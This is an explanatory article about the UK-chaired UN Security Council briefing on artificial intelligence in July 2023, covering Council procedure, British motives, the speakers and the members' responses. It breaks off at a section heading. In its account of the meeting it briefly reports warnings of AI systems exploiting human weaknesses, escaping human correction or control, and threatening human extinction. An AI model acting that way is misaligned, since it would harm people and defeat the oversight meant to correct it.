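# James Cleverly and the UN Security Council's first meeting on artificial intelligence, July 2023

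## The Security Council presidency and the UK's programme for July 2023

On 18 July 2023 James Cleverly, then the United Kingdom's Foreign Secretary, chaired the United Nations Security Council's first formal meeting solely on artificial intelligence (AI). The meeting, in New York, covered the opportunities and risks of AI for international peace and security. Cleverly chaired it because the UK held the Council's presidency that month.

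Cleverly, a Conservative member of parliament and Army Reserve officer, was Foreign Secretary from September 2022 to November 2023, under Liz Truss and then Rishi Sunak. The Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US), and the General Assembly, where all UN members sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions, send peacekeeping missions and adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it.

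### How a president brings a new theme to the Council

The presidency rotates among the Council's members each calendar month, in English alphabetical order. The Council already had this rule in 1946. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates held the presidency in June, the UK in July and the US in August. The president runs the meetings and represents the Council "under the authority of the Security Council", so he or she acts for the other 14 members and has no power over them.

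The Security Council's written rules give a president little scope to introduce a new theme. Rule 7 limits the agenda to matters that a state, a UN organ or the Secretary-General has raised in a communication, and matters that the Council left unfinished or put off. *Which of the Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified or suspended* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) explains that, in practice, most items now come from informal agreement among the members, who record it in the calendar they adopt at the start of each presidency. A government that wants the Council to discuss something new has to get it into that calendar.

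The calendar is formally called the provisional programme of work. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, drafts it. The incoming president goes through the draft with each member separately, adjusts it and presents it to all of them in informal consultations, according to *About the UN Security Council* by Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work. The programme stays provisional after these consultations because a war or a coup can displace anything on it. Members adopted the July 2023 programme on 3 July.

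Earlier decisions determine much of the Council's business each month, for example when a mandate is about to expire or a six-monthly report is due. The president adds signature events. Security Council Report's *Programme of Work for July 2023* (2023) lists three for the UK: a briefing on AI, an open debate on sexual violence in conflict and an open debate on children and armed conflict. The two open debates take place every year, whoever presides, so AI was the only one of the three subjects that the Council would not have discussed anyway.

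The UK followed common practice by placing AI under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", a title broad enough for almost any subject. Security Council Report's *Status Update since our June Forecast* (2023) records that a month earlier the United Arab Emirates held a debate on climate change under the similar heading "Threats to international peace and security". Broad headings help a president because members need only agree to hold a single meeting on AI or the climate, without accepting that the subject deserves a permanent place on the Council's agenda.

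The president also proposes the format. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current version of its working methods, defines an open debate as a meeting where states outside the Council may ask to speak, and a briefing as one where invited speakers inform the Council and its members may then make statements. The UK made the sexual violence meeting an open debate and the AI meeting a briefing, so the 178 UN members outside the Council had no speaking role in the AI meeting.

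The UK circulated its concept note on 14 July, four days before the meeting. Presidents commonly do this for thematic meetings, which gives ministries time to prepare. The UK asked members how they could promote the safe and responsible development of AI, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and how the Council could watch for the risk that AI would worsen conflicts. These questions appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published by Security Council Report on 17 July.

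In a forecast of 2 July, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Security Council Report named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, as the likely experts alongside the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Cleverly instead invited Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under Rule 39, which allows the Council to hear outside experts.

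The Council's president normally speaks for their own country after all the other members, but may go first if nobody objects. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that Cleverly spoke for the UK straight after the experts and before the other 14 members, then announced that he was resuming his functions as president.

### What a president cannot do alone

All of this depends on the other members agreeing, or at least not objecting, as two votes in July 2023 show. On 6 July Russia challenged Ukraine's request to take part in a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme. The members let Ukraine in by 12 votes to 2, with Mozambique abstaining. China and Russia voted against, but the veto does not apply to procedural questions of this kind. On 26 July a proposal to hear a speaker from civil society failed, with 3 votes in favour and 12 abstentions. If enough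 members had objected to Clark or Zeng, they could have kept either of them out.

Getting the Council to agree on an outcome is much harder than arranging a meeting. A resolution requires nine votes and no veto. A presidential statement, the next most formal kind of text, requires the agreement of all 15 members. This was difficult in 2023, when members had been unable to agree on a statement on West Africa and the Sahel for more than a year and a half. The UK planned the AI meeting without an outcome, so it avoided that negotiation and members would take on no new obligations.

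Students of the Council have long asked how much its presidency matters. Davidson Nicol, an academic cited in Wikipedia's *Presidency of the United Nations Security Council*, thought that the role "should not be exaggerated", though he believed that the Council's work and reputation depend a good deal on the calibre and style of the person in the chair. The UK's July presidency supports at least his warning, because it gave the UK control over a subject, a date and a list of speakers but almost no control over the month's most urgent decision.

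### The month, day by day

The UN Secretariat's newsletter *UN Security Council in Review* (2023) and Security Council Report's *Status Update since our July Forecast* (2023) together show the main formal business.

| Date in July | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Children and armed conflict (annual open debate) | No decision |
| 6 | Haiti; Iran's nuclear programme | Vote to admit Ukraine to the Iran meeting |
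| 10 | UN mission in Hodeidah, Yemen | Unanimous renewal for a year |
| 11 | Cross-border aid to Syria | Both draft resolutions fail |
| 12 | Colombia; Cyprus | Press statements on both, Colombia's on 20 July |
| 13 | International Criminal Court's work on Darfur | No decision |
| 14 | Sexual violence in conflict (annual open debate); UN office in Haiti | No decision from the debate; unanimous renewal for Haiti |
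| 17 | Ukraine, with Cleverly in the chair | No decision |
| 18 | Artificial intelligence, with Cleverly in the chair | No decision |
| 25 | West Africa and the Sahel | No decision |
| 27 | Central African Republic sanctions; Israel and the Palestinians | Renewal of the sanctions, with China and Russia abstaining |
| 28 | Military heads of UN peacekeeping missions | No decision |
| 31 | Ukraine | No decision |

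The most important item was the vote on aid to Syria. Since 2014 the Council had authorised the UN to bring aid into parts of Syria outside government control without the Syrian government's consent. By 2020 only one of the original four crossings was left, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, and its authorisation ran out on 10 July 2023. Barbara Woodward, the UK's ambassador to the UN and the Council's president for most of the month, had told reporters a week earlier that "if it were up to us alone" there would be at least three crossings for at least 12 months. Brazil and Switzerland, which led the drafting, proposed one crossing for 12 months, but Russia would accept only six months. The members postponed a vote planned for 7 July, kept negotiating over the weekend and arrived at a compromise of nine months.

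On 11 July Russia vetoed the compromise, which won 13 votes, with China abstaining. Russia's own six-month draft got only its own vote and China's; the UK, France and the US voted against it and the ten elected members abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations* gives the count. After earlier Russian vetoes on the subject, further bargaining had eventually produced a text, but this time Russia would not go on negotiating. On 13 July Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months, on conditions that the UN's humanitarian office found partly unworkable. Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast August 2023* (2023) covers these events in detail under the heading of the mechanism's "demise". The nine-year-old aid operation lost its legal basis in the Council during the UK's presidency,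 against the wishes of the UK and most other members.

The debate on sexual violence in conflict on 14 July went more smoothly. Lord Ahmad of Wimbledon, a Foreign Office minister and the Prime Minister's special representative on the subject, chaired it. The Council heard from Pramila Patten, the UN's special representative on sexual violence in conflict, an adviser to the Women's League of Burma, and a survivor identified only as Nadine. The debate was about how to carry out resolutions the Council had already adopted, and it produced no new text.

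Cleverly came to New York for two meetings. On 17 July he chaired the first, the Council's regular briefing on Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then in its seventeenth month. Russia announced the same day that it would stop taking part in the Black Sea Grain Initiative, the July 2022 deal that had let Ukraine export grain by sea. Asked on 3 July about the chances of a renewal, Woodward had said that she was not particularly hopeful and had accused Russia of playing "brinkmanship with the food on people's tables". The deal lapsed, and the Council met on Ukraine again on 21, 26 and 31 July.

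At the same press conference, Woodward called for a larger Council, according to the United Nations' summary, *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. The UK wanted permanent seats for Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, and permanent African representation. "It's high time the Council entered the 2020s," she said. When a journalist asked about a seat for an Arab country, she said the UK supported only those four countries and African representation, which could include an Arab state. She could not make these changes as Council president, because new permanent seats require an amendment to the UN Charter. Two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council, must ratify any amendment.

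AI was the subject of one of the Council's 25 formal meetings from 5 to 31 July. The Council numbers these meetings in sequence; the debate on 5 July was the 9366th and the Ukraine meeting on 31 July was the 9390th. Ukraine came up on five different days, as did the agenda item that covers Syria and Yemen.

Even so, the press treated AI as the main event. An Associated Press story in the Jamaica Observer, *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence*, described it as the centrepiece of the presidency. *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), from the UN news site PassBlue, called it a "top-priority debate". Reporters were following the UK's own lead. On 3 July Woodward called AI "our signature event this month" and sexual violence in conflict the second, according to Spreaker's *United Kingdom and the UN Security Council*.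 "Centrepiece" would be badly wrong as a description of how the Council spent its July, but it is fair if it means what the UK most wanted people to notice. AI was new, the UK had picked it freely, and both the Foreign Secretary and the Secretary-General came to speak. It also served Sunak's plans for an AI safety summit that autumn.

### In what sense the meeting was the first

On the day, Guterres thanked the UK for "the first debate on artificial intelligence" ever held in the Council, and Cleverly made the broader claim that it was the Council's "first-ever discussion" of the subject. Security Council Report's forecast of 2 July was the most careful, describing it as the first formal Council meeting to focus exclusively on AI. The claim needs both "formal" and "exclusively" to be accurate.

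The July 2023 meeting is described as the Council's first "exclusively" on AI because the Council had already held three meetings on related subjects. It discussed cybersecurity by video link on 29 June 2021, technology in peacekeeping on 18 August 2021, and technology and security on 23 May 2022. AI came up in some of these discussions, but as one technology among several.

The July 2023 meeting is called the Council's first "formal" meeting on AI because China had already raised the subject informally. In May 2021, when it held the presidency, China organised an Arria-formula meeting with Kenya and Mexico, both then members of the Council, on what emerging technologies meant for peace and security. On 18 July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Council that the 2021 meeting had brought emerging technologies "such as AI to the Council's attention for the first time".

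Arria-formula meetings are informal gatherings where Council members hear outside speakers, but the Council itself is not in session and cannot decide anything. Zhang's claim does not contradict the narrow version of the British one, because the earlier Chinese meeting was informal and covered a range of technologies, while the British meeting was formal and covered only AI. Zhang's claim does count against Cleverly's broader phrase, since Council members had been discussing AI, in one setting or another, for two years before he took the chair.

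## Why the government chose AI, March to July 2023

The UK had last held the Council's presidency in April 2022, when its signature subjects were sexual violence in conflict and Covid-19 in war zones, as PassBlue noted in a 27 June 2023 interview with James Kariuki, the UK's deputy ambassador to the UN. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring British ministers were treating AI as a matter of foreign policy.

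### From a technology strategy to a summit

On 22 March 2023 Cleverly and Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023) to Parliament. It covered AI, quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors and telecoms, and its main theme was rivalry between states. In a joint statement of the same title, published by UK Parliament, the two ministers wrote that competition "between authoritarian and liberal values" would define how technologies shape the future. Cleverly wanted "the free world" to shape global technology standards, and named the United States, Japan and Australia as partners. At the launch he spoke of "malign influences that seek to use tech against us", quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches international tech strategy as tool of diplomacy*.

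The chapter on AI already contained much of what the UK later presented in New York. The government promised a proactive approach to "AI safety and existential risks". It also wanted countries to work together on general AI, broadly meaning systems that could match people across most intellectual work, and expected such systems to bring challenges well beyond those of existing AI. Its five international priorities for AI included playing a leading role on the subject in bodies such as the UN and starting "an inclusive international dialogue" on current and future risks. The government did not name the Security Council in either of these priorities, but a meeting there would serve both.

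A week later, on 29 March, Donelan published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper setting out the government's proposals for regulating AI at home. The government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would apply a set of principles in their own sectors, and Parliament might later require them to take the principles into account. The government also wrote that it had to act quickly "to continue to lead the international conversation on AI governance".

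In her foreword to the white paper, Donelan cited physical harm, damage to mental health and threats to national security as examples of AI's risks. Two months later, on 24 May, Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the government's account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives agreed to work with the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. Sunak told them that work on AI safety would increasingly be international and that the UK was well placed to lead the discussion.

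On 7 June, before meeting President Biden in Washington, Sunak announced that the UK would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, referred to a warning from dozens of experts the week before that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. Its single sentence on the UN, further down, said that in July the Foreign Secretary would convene the Security Council's first briefing on the opportunities and risks of AI.

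The UN plan was therefore public almost four weeks before Woodward presented the July programme. The government had also announced the Council meeting three weeks before the AI World Congress, held in London on 28 and 29 June, so the congress cannot have prompted the plan. According to Security Council Report's *Overview* (2023), the UK meant the meeting to build on the congress, which may have supplied material.

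### Two sets of principles

The March strategy was based on four principles: open, responsible, secure and resilient. The government defined them first for technology in general and then for AI. On 18 July, in *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly presented the same four principles to the Council as "irreducible" and as the foundation of the UK's vision for AI.

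| Principle | Strategy, all technologies | Strategy, AI | Cleverly at the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Support personal freedom, democratic values, innovation and trade | Promote pro-innovation rules, liberty and democracy; reject AI that supports authoritarianism | AI should support freedom and democracy |
| Responsible | Respect the rule of law and human rights; support sustainable growth | Embed UK values in international agreements; set standards on bias, safety and privacy | AI should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights |
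| Secure | Make technology safe and predictable by design; protect privacy and property | Protect the UK's AI sector from hostile actors; improve cyber security | AI should be safe and predictable by design, and safeguard property, privacy and national security |
| Resilient | Make technology reliable and trusted; control sensitive technology | Assess risks early with key allies; promote robust, explainable AI | The public should trust AI, and critical systems need protection |

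Cleverly's wording is close to the general definitions, with "AI" in place of "technologies". He left out the AI version's sharper language about hostile actors, key allies and rejecting authoritarian uses. He was probably being tactful, since China and Russia were in the room and he was asking for "global unity on essential principles". But he kept "freedom and democracy", which was not very neutral wording for that audience.

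The white paper's five principles are different:

- AI should be safe, secure and robust
- its workings should be open to view and possible to explain, as far as the case requires
- it should treat people fairly
- someone should oversee it and answer for it
- people should be able to challenge harmful decisions and get redress

The white paper's five principles were for British regulators dealing with companies and the people their systems affect. Both this list and the government's international one cover safety and security, but the international one adds democracy and leaves out fairness and redress. Before the meeting, PassBlue and Security Council Report both pointed readers to the white paper as background, and PassBlue listed its five principles. Cleverly used the international principles, which he had launched himself.

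### The reasons officials gave

Kariuki told PassBlue that the UK would use its presidency to focus on the greatest threats to peace "of today and tomorrow". He described Ukraine as the threat of today and "future technologies" as something to rally international cooperation around. He said the UK wanted a "serious discussion" of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how "inclusive international cooperation" could promote its safe and responsible use. He did not describe a particular danger for the Council to address.

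Two days later Cleverly spoke at Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. In the speech, *Multilateral reform* (2023), he set out five priorities for reforming international institutions. The last was AI and quantum computing, and the others were Security Council membership, the international financial institutions, the public finances of poorer countries, and trade. He said technology "knows no national borders", so the UK was "championing a multilateral approach" to AI. He then mentioned the Council meeting and Sunak's summit one after the other. Earlier in the speech he had said that many governments valued the multilateral system but felt that rich countries were hoarding power in it. A discussion of AI at the UN fitted that argument better than one among the "like-minded nations" of the March strategy, although most countries have no seat on the Council.

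Woodward repeated Cleverly's phrase "gigantic technological leap forward" at her press conference on 3 July, telling reporters that humanity stood "on the precipice" of it. She was more specific than he had been about the benefits. According to VOA's *UN to Hold First Meeting on Potential AI Threats to Global Peace*, she said AI could help UN development programmes, aid operations and peacekeepers, and could help prevent conflict by collecting and analysing data. It might also narrow the gap between developing and developed countries. She said the meeting would let the Council's 15 members hear from experts and start a discussion, and Sunak's summit would then allow "a truly global multilateral discussion".

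She also gave the plainest military reasons of any official. She said it was not difficult to imagine what would happen if nobody regulated autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, or if AI controlled nuclear weapons. The United Nations recorded both examples in its summary. That month she also told Ben Donaldson of the United Nations Association – UK, a campaigning charity, that the UK's main concerns would be "autonomous weapons and nuclear".

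Donaldson's organisation, UNA-UK, held her to this in *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023). It noted that Cleverly had touched on accountability for decisions in battle but had not explicitly mentioned autonomous weapons. It hoped the UK would take the issue to the General Assembly, where support for a treaty was building, because weapons talks in Geneva had reached "a dead end".

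In its press release on the day of the meeting, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, the government gave cooperation as the main reason, arguing that countries had to work together so that AI and the rules for it would develop responsibly and benefit society. It wrote much less about war than about Britain. It ranked the UK third in the world on several measures of AI, said the sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed more than 50,000 people, and traced British leadership back to talks with the G7 group of large advanced economies in 2016. Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan, said the UK was "at the heart of the global conversation on AI". One of the two points at the top of the release was that the session came ahead of the summit.

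### The concept note

The UK made its fullest case for a Council discussion in the concept note attached to Woodward's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). The UN issued the letter and note as document S/2023/528 on 17 July, the day before the meeting.

The UK began by describing large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a shift from AI built for one task to models that could do many. It cited a Bloomberg forecast that the market for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032.

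Most of the suggested uses in UN peace work involved gathering or sorting information faster. AI might improve early warning of conflict, detect ceasefire breaches in real time and make mine clearance more accurate. It might also help peacekeepers plan missions and understand what was happening around them. The UN was already exploring a tool that would let mediators consult large groups of people at once, in local languages and dialects, and analyse the answers by demographic group. The UN refugee agency's Project Jetson used data to forecast when people would be forced from their homes, so that aid could be ready before they arrived. The UK also thought that AI could help monitor sanctions and verify suspected breaches of the rules against spreading weapons of mass destruction.

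The note then went beyond peace and security to drug discovery, weather prediction, financial fraud and personalised education. The Security Council had no obvious role in any of these, though they may be good uses of AI.

The section on risks began with the most extreme. According to the UK, many leading experts had warned that "more general AI technologies – as yet undeveloped" might endanger humanity. The UK put this cautiously, attributing the warning to others, noting that the technology did not yet exist, and giving the matter one sentence. It then turned to "AI frontier risks", the dangers of new capabilities in the most advanced systems, including misuse in biology, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction.

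The UK discussed disinformation in the most detail. It warned that realistic fake images, video and audio could spread fear during a conflict, interfere with an election or turn people against UN missions. It cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. The UK also warned that hostile actors could hijack poorly secured AI systems and shut them down or manipulate them.

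The UK wrote that widespread military use of AI would "change the nature of armed conflict", for better or worse. Autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons do not appear in the note, although Woodward, who signed the covering letter, had singled out both dangers on 3 July. She did not explain in the letter why the note omitted them. The UK may have wanted to keep a long-running dispute about banning autonomous weapons out of a meeting that it hoped would be consensual.

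The UK proposed a modest role for the Council. Members could champion AI as a tool for preventing conflict, give civil society experts a platform, and affirm the importance of inclusive international cooperation and human rights. They could also take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions". Only this last suggestion involved the Council's powers, which it could use, for example, to tell a peacekeeping mission to monitor AI-generated disinformation. The UK did not propose a new body, binding rules or a second meeting, and the note does not mention the autumn summit.

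Its three questions for speakers were similarly broad. The one about the risk that AI would worsen conflicts was the closest to the Council's normal business. The UK's question about safe and responsible AI also covered how to seize AI's opportunities for sustainable development, which is mainly the work of other parts of the UN. Its question about the UN's own peace work also covered the safeguards that peace operations might need as AI changed them. Speakers could address almost any aspect of AI under one of the three, which made it easy to take part but gave critics such as Russia grounds to ask why the Council was discussing AI.

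### The choice of speakers

The concept note also confirmed Clark and Zeng as the expert speakers. On 2 July, Security Council Report had said it expected Hassabis and Lee. Woodward's letter did not explain the change, and neither did Security Council Report when it reported the new names on 17 July. The UK may not have changed its mind, because British officials had not announced the first pair, and Kariuki had spoken only of "two AI experts".

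Each pair included a co-founder of a leading Western AI company and a prominent figure in Chinese AI. In its press release, the government introduced Zeng partly as co-director of the China-UK Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, so he had a British connection too. With Clark in place of Hassabis, the UK lost the chance to put the head of a London-based AI company before the Council. Anthropic is American, although it had opened a London office in May and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly welcomed the summit.

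Clark (2023), in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, called the invitation "a huge honor". He took it as a sign that AI had gone from a minor policy topic to a concern of the major powers. He wanted to stress to his audience both the technology's inherent safety problems and the political power that comes from developing it.

### Leadership as a motive

Several news organisations saw British ambition as a further motive. Reuters' *UN Security Council to hold first talks on AI risks* (2023) said that Britain "has been seeking a global leadership role in AI regulation". Massoud made the same connection in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*, a report for the Emirati newspaper The National. City A.M.'s *Cleverly calls for global cooperation at first UN Security Council meeting* attributed the ambition to Sunak personally. Security Council Report wrote on 2 July that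 the meeting "appears to be part of the broader campaign by the UK" to draw attention to the challenges of AI, and by 17 July had dropped the word "appears" from this assessment.

PassBlue made the strongest claim, in a headline that said the UK was "angling for global oversight of AI through the UN". Kariuki had told its reporter about discussion and cooperation, and the concept note does not propose UN oversight. Sunak was interested in global oversight, but he wanted it based in Britain. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he was due to tell technology leaders on 12 June that he wanted the UK to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation. It described him as positioning the country as a potential home for a global regulator.

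The wish to lead was thus government policy, stated openly since March. The journalists inferred that the UK was using its month chairing the Council to pursue it. No official said so, but the press release of 7 June came close. Directly after the sentence about the Security Council, the government wrote that the UK was "well-placed to convene discussions on the future of AI".

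## The meeting of 18 July 2023 and the dispute over its place in the Council

The meeting began at 10.05 a.m. and lasted a little over two hours. Guterres spoke first, followed by Clark, Zeng and Cleverly, who spoke for the UK. The other 14 members spoke in this order: Japan, Mozambique, the United Arab Emirates, China, the United States, Brazil, Switzerland, Ghana, France, Ecuador, Malta, Gabon, Albania and Russia. Cleverly was the only foreign minister at the meeting. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates sent more junior ministers, and the other 11 members were represented by their diplomats in New York.

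Cleverly chaired only part of the meeting. The official record of the UN Security Council names both him and Woodward as president. China's ambassador, speaking fifth among the members, welcomed "His Excellency" to the chair, but Albania's ambassador, speaking second from last, addressed "Madam President". Woodward was therefore presiding when Russia, the final speaker, questioned whether the meeting should have taken place in the Council.

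### Cleverly's argument

Cleverly's speech was about 500 words. He began with Alan Turing and Christopher Strachey, two British computing pioneers, and said that the biggest changes from AI were still to come. He expected "immense" gains, including medical discoveries and higher productivity. He said AI might also help countries adapt to climate change, fight corruption, improve education and reduce violent conflict.

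Most of these gains had little to do with the Security Council, and he turned next to the reason for meeting there. "But we are here today," Cleverly said, "because AI will affect the work of this Council." He gave five examples:

- AI could strengthen or upset strategic stability, meaning a balance in which nuclear powers see no advantage in attacking first
- it challenged basic assumptions about defence and deterrence
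- it raised moral questions about who answers for lethal decisions in battle
- it was changing the speed, scale and spread of disinformation, which harmed democracy and stability
- it could help states and armed groups seek weapons of mass destruction, although it could also help to stop them

This part of the speech was fewer than 100 words long. Cleverly did not name a conflict, a weapon or an incident, and disinformation was the only harm he described as already happening. He did not say what the Council should do about any of the five. He concluded that countries urgently needed to shape "the global governance of transformative technologies" because AI "knows no borders", and then set out the UK's four principles.

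He then listed eight organisations and initiatives whose work the UK wanted to build on or join. They included two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, as well as the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe, which most countries do not belong to. The General Assembly was not on the list. Finally, he told the Council about the UK's autumn summit, where world leaders would consider the risks of AI and decide how to reduce them together. The summit was the only action he announced, and it would take place outside the UN, with the UK choosing the guests.

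Cleverly said little about the danger that had most prompted the summit. He mentioned "risks to humanity" once, when he asked AI companies to work with governments, but did not explain what they were. He did not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people would be unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system.

Two of the speakers before him had been much blunter. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Zeng told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he thought, AI might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what humans, life or death were, and nobody had yet found a way to protect people from this. In the long term, he said, humans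 had given superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) no practical reason to protect them, and a solution might take decades.

Several members took up the theme after Cleverly spoke. China wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". Ecuador's ambassador raised the problem of alignment, or how to make sure AI serves people and does not destroy them. Cleverly did not explain why he left out this larger danger. He may have wanted to keep to dangers the Council already dealt with, or to leave this one for the summit.

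### What the briefers proposed

Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body on AI. He offered three models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He seemed to want the new body to do some of each job. It would gather expertise for governments that lacked it and run whatever monitoring and governance system governments agreed on.

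He acknowledged that powerful models were already available to the public, that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders almost without trace, and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board, which would report on the options by the end of 2023. He also called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control, and for agreement that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

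Guterres urged the Council to "exercise leadership" on AI, but he addressed nearly all these proposals to the UN's members as a whole. He thought the 2024 Summit of the Future, open to all members, would be the best occasion for many of the decisions.

Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies like his own. He compared the industry's position to building engines without understanding combustion. Developers could not predict everything a system would do, and users kept finding new purposes for it, some of them harmful. A system that helped scientists understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon.

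Clark wanted governments to invest in the ability to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and flaws. He said there were no standards, or even best practices, for checking the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, so companies knew far more about their products than governments did. He predicted that regulation based on "grand policy ideas" without good measurement would fail. Clark had a commercial interest in how governments regulated AI, and he himself warned that without this investment there was a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. His proposal was practical, but governments could carry it out without the Security Council.

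Zeng proposed a Council working group on AI for peace and security, which would study near-term and long-term problems and advise members. It was the only major proposal that the Council could have adopted by itself. He thought experts would agree more easily than diplomats, at least on scientific and technical questions. No member endorsed the idea in its speech that morning.

### The members' statements

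In the debate, Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read an opening paragraph and then said that ChatGPT had written it, with some "conceptual imprecisions". Switzerland's ambassador quoted a robot, and Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that only humans had worked on his speech.

Human control over weapons had broad support. The United States wanted a human chain of command to answer for any military use of AI, and asked other countries to endorse a political declaration it had proposed earlier that year. Malta wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Switzerland supported a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions. Six members said little or nothing directly about whether the Council should write rules for AI, but made other requests.

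| Member | Main concerns | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Rulers using AI as a tool of power | Use AI to improve the Council's own working methods and to monitor sanctions |
| Mozambique | Loss of control; unequal access to data, computing power and skills | A treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerges; sharing of technology |
| United Arab Emirates | Governments falling behind the technology | Common rules soon, but light enough for emerging economies to innovate |
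| France | Cyberattacks and cheap mass disinformation | A framework for autonomous weapons, through the existing talks in Geneva |
| Ecuador | Autonomous weapons; AI's possible link to nuclear weapons | A legally binding international framework |
| Gabon | Terrorists and criminals using AI | UN rules with proper controls; training so that local people can keep using the technology after peacekeepers leave |

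The official record shows that Mozambique's minister asked for a treaty on the condition that credible evidence of a real risk emerged. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omitted this condition and reported that Mozambique had noted "credible evidence" of such a risk.

The same summary also covers the dispute over the Council's role poorly. It omits Brazil's and Ghana's objections, and reports Russia's only as a remark about duplicating other work on autonomous weapons. Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), a Reuters story, did report that Russia had questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI.

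### Russia's objections

Security Council Report predicted on 17 July that members would disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, objected most strongly, saying that the unknowns about AI still far outnumbered the knowns, so the choice of the Council was "not obvious to us". He said the UK's concept note contained "no concrete arguments" connecting AI to international peace and security, only a list of technological trends that could apply to any subject.

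This was too harsh, because the UK had named specific uses, such as monitoring ceasefires, and specific dangers, such as disinformation aimed at UN missions. But Polyanskiy had found a real weakness, because the evidence was thin. The survey of peacekeepers in Woodward's note covered false information whether or not AI had produced it, and the note did not describe any conflict that AI had made worse.

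Other speakers only partly filled the gap. Guterres said that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting UN peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, which would link AI directly to the Council's work, but he gave no example. France's ambassador cited disinformation campaigns in the Central African Republic, Mali and Ukraine without saying that AI was behind them. Ghana's ambassador gave a positive example, saying that AI had helped to gauge how Libyans would react to policies, and credited this, perhaps too generously, with improving Libya's position in the 2022 Global Peace Index.

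Polyanskiy then undermined his own case. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace and security, and he read out its reply. The system answered that AI could have a positive effect but could also pose threats, and gave three: cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy concluded that the connection was "somewhat artificial" and that AI agreed with him, which it plainly had not. (The UN's press summary attributed parts of the machine's answer to Polyanskiy himself.)

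He also accused American intelligence services of interfering with technology companies, and Western governments of tolerating online calls to kill Russians. He said the main threat came from AI's "unscrupulous champions" in the West, not from AI itself. If these claims were true, they would be a reason to think that AI did affect relations between states.

His point about duplication was stronger. Government experts were already discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A General Assembly working group open to every UN member was discussing the security of information and communications technology. Russia had a stake in that working group because it had introduced the 2018 resolution that created the first such group.

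These two forums covered only part of the subject, however. According to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), the Assembly had dealt with information technology and security since 1998, but the UN had no comparable long-standing process for AI. In July 2023 a Council discussion of how AI might affect peacekeeping or sanctions was therefore much less likely to duplicate other work than one about autonomous weapons, which might well have repeated the talks in Geneva.

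Russia also opposed any "supranational oversight bodies" for AI, meaning bodies with authority over states, and any attempt by one country to impose its rules on others. Polyanskiy wanted states to lead on regulation and to reach universal agreements as equals. These objections applied to a strong version of Guterres's new body more than to the meeting, since the UK had not proposed any oversight by the Council.

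### Brazil's and Ghana's objections

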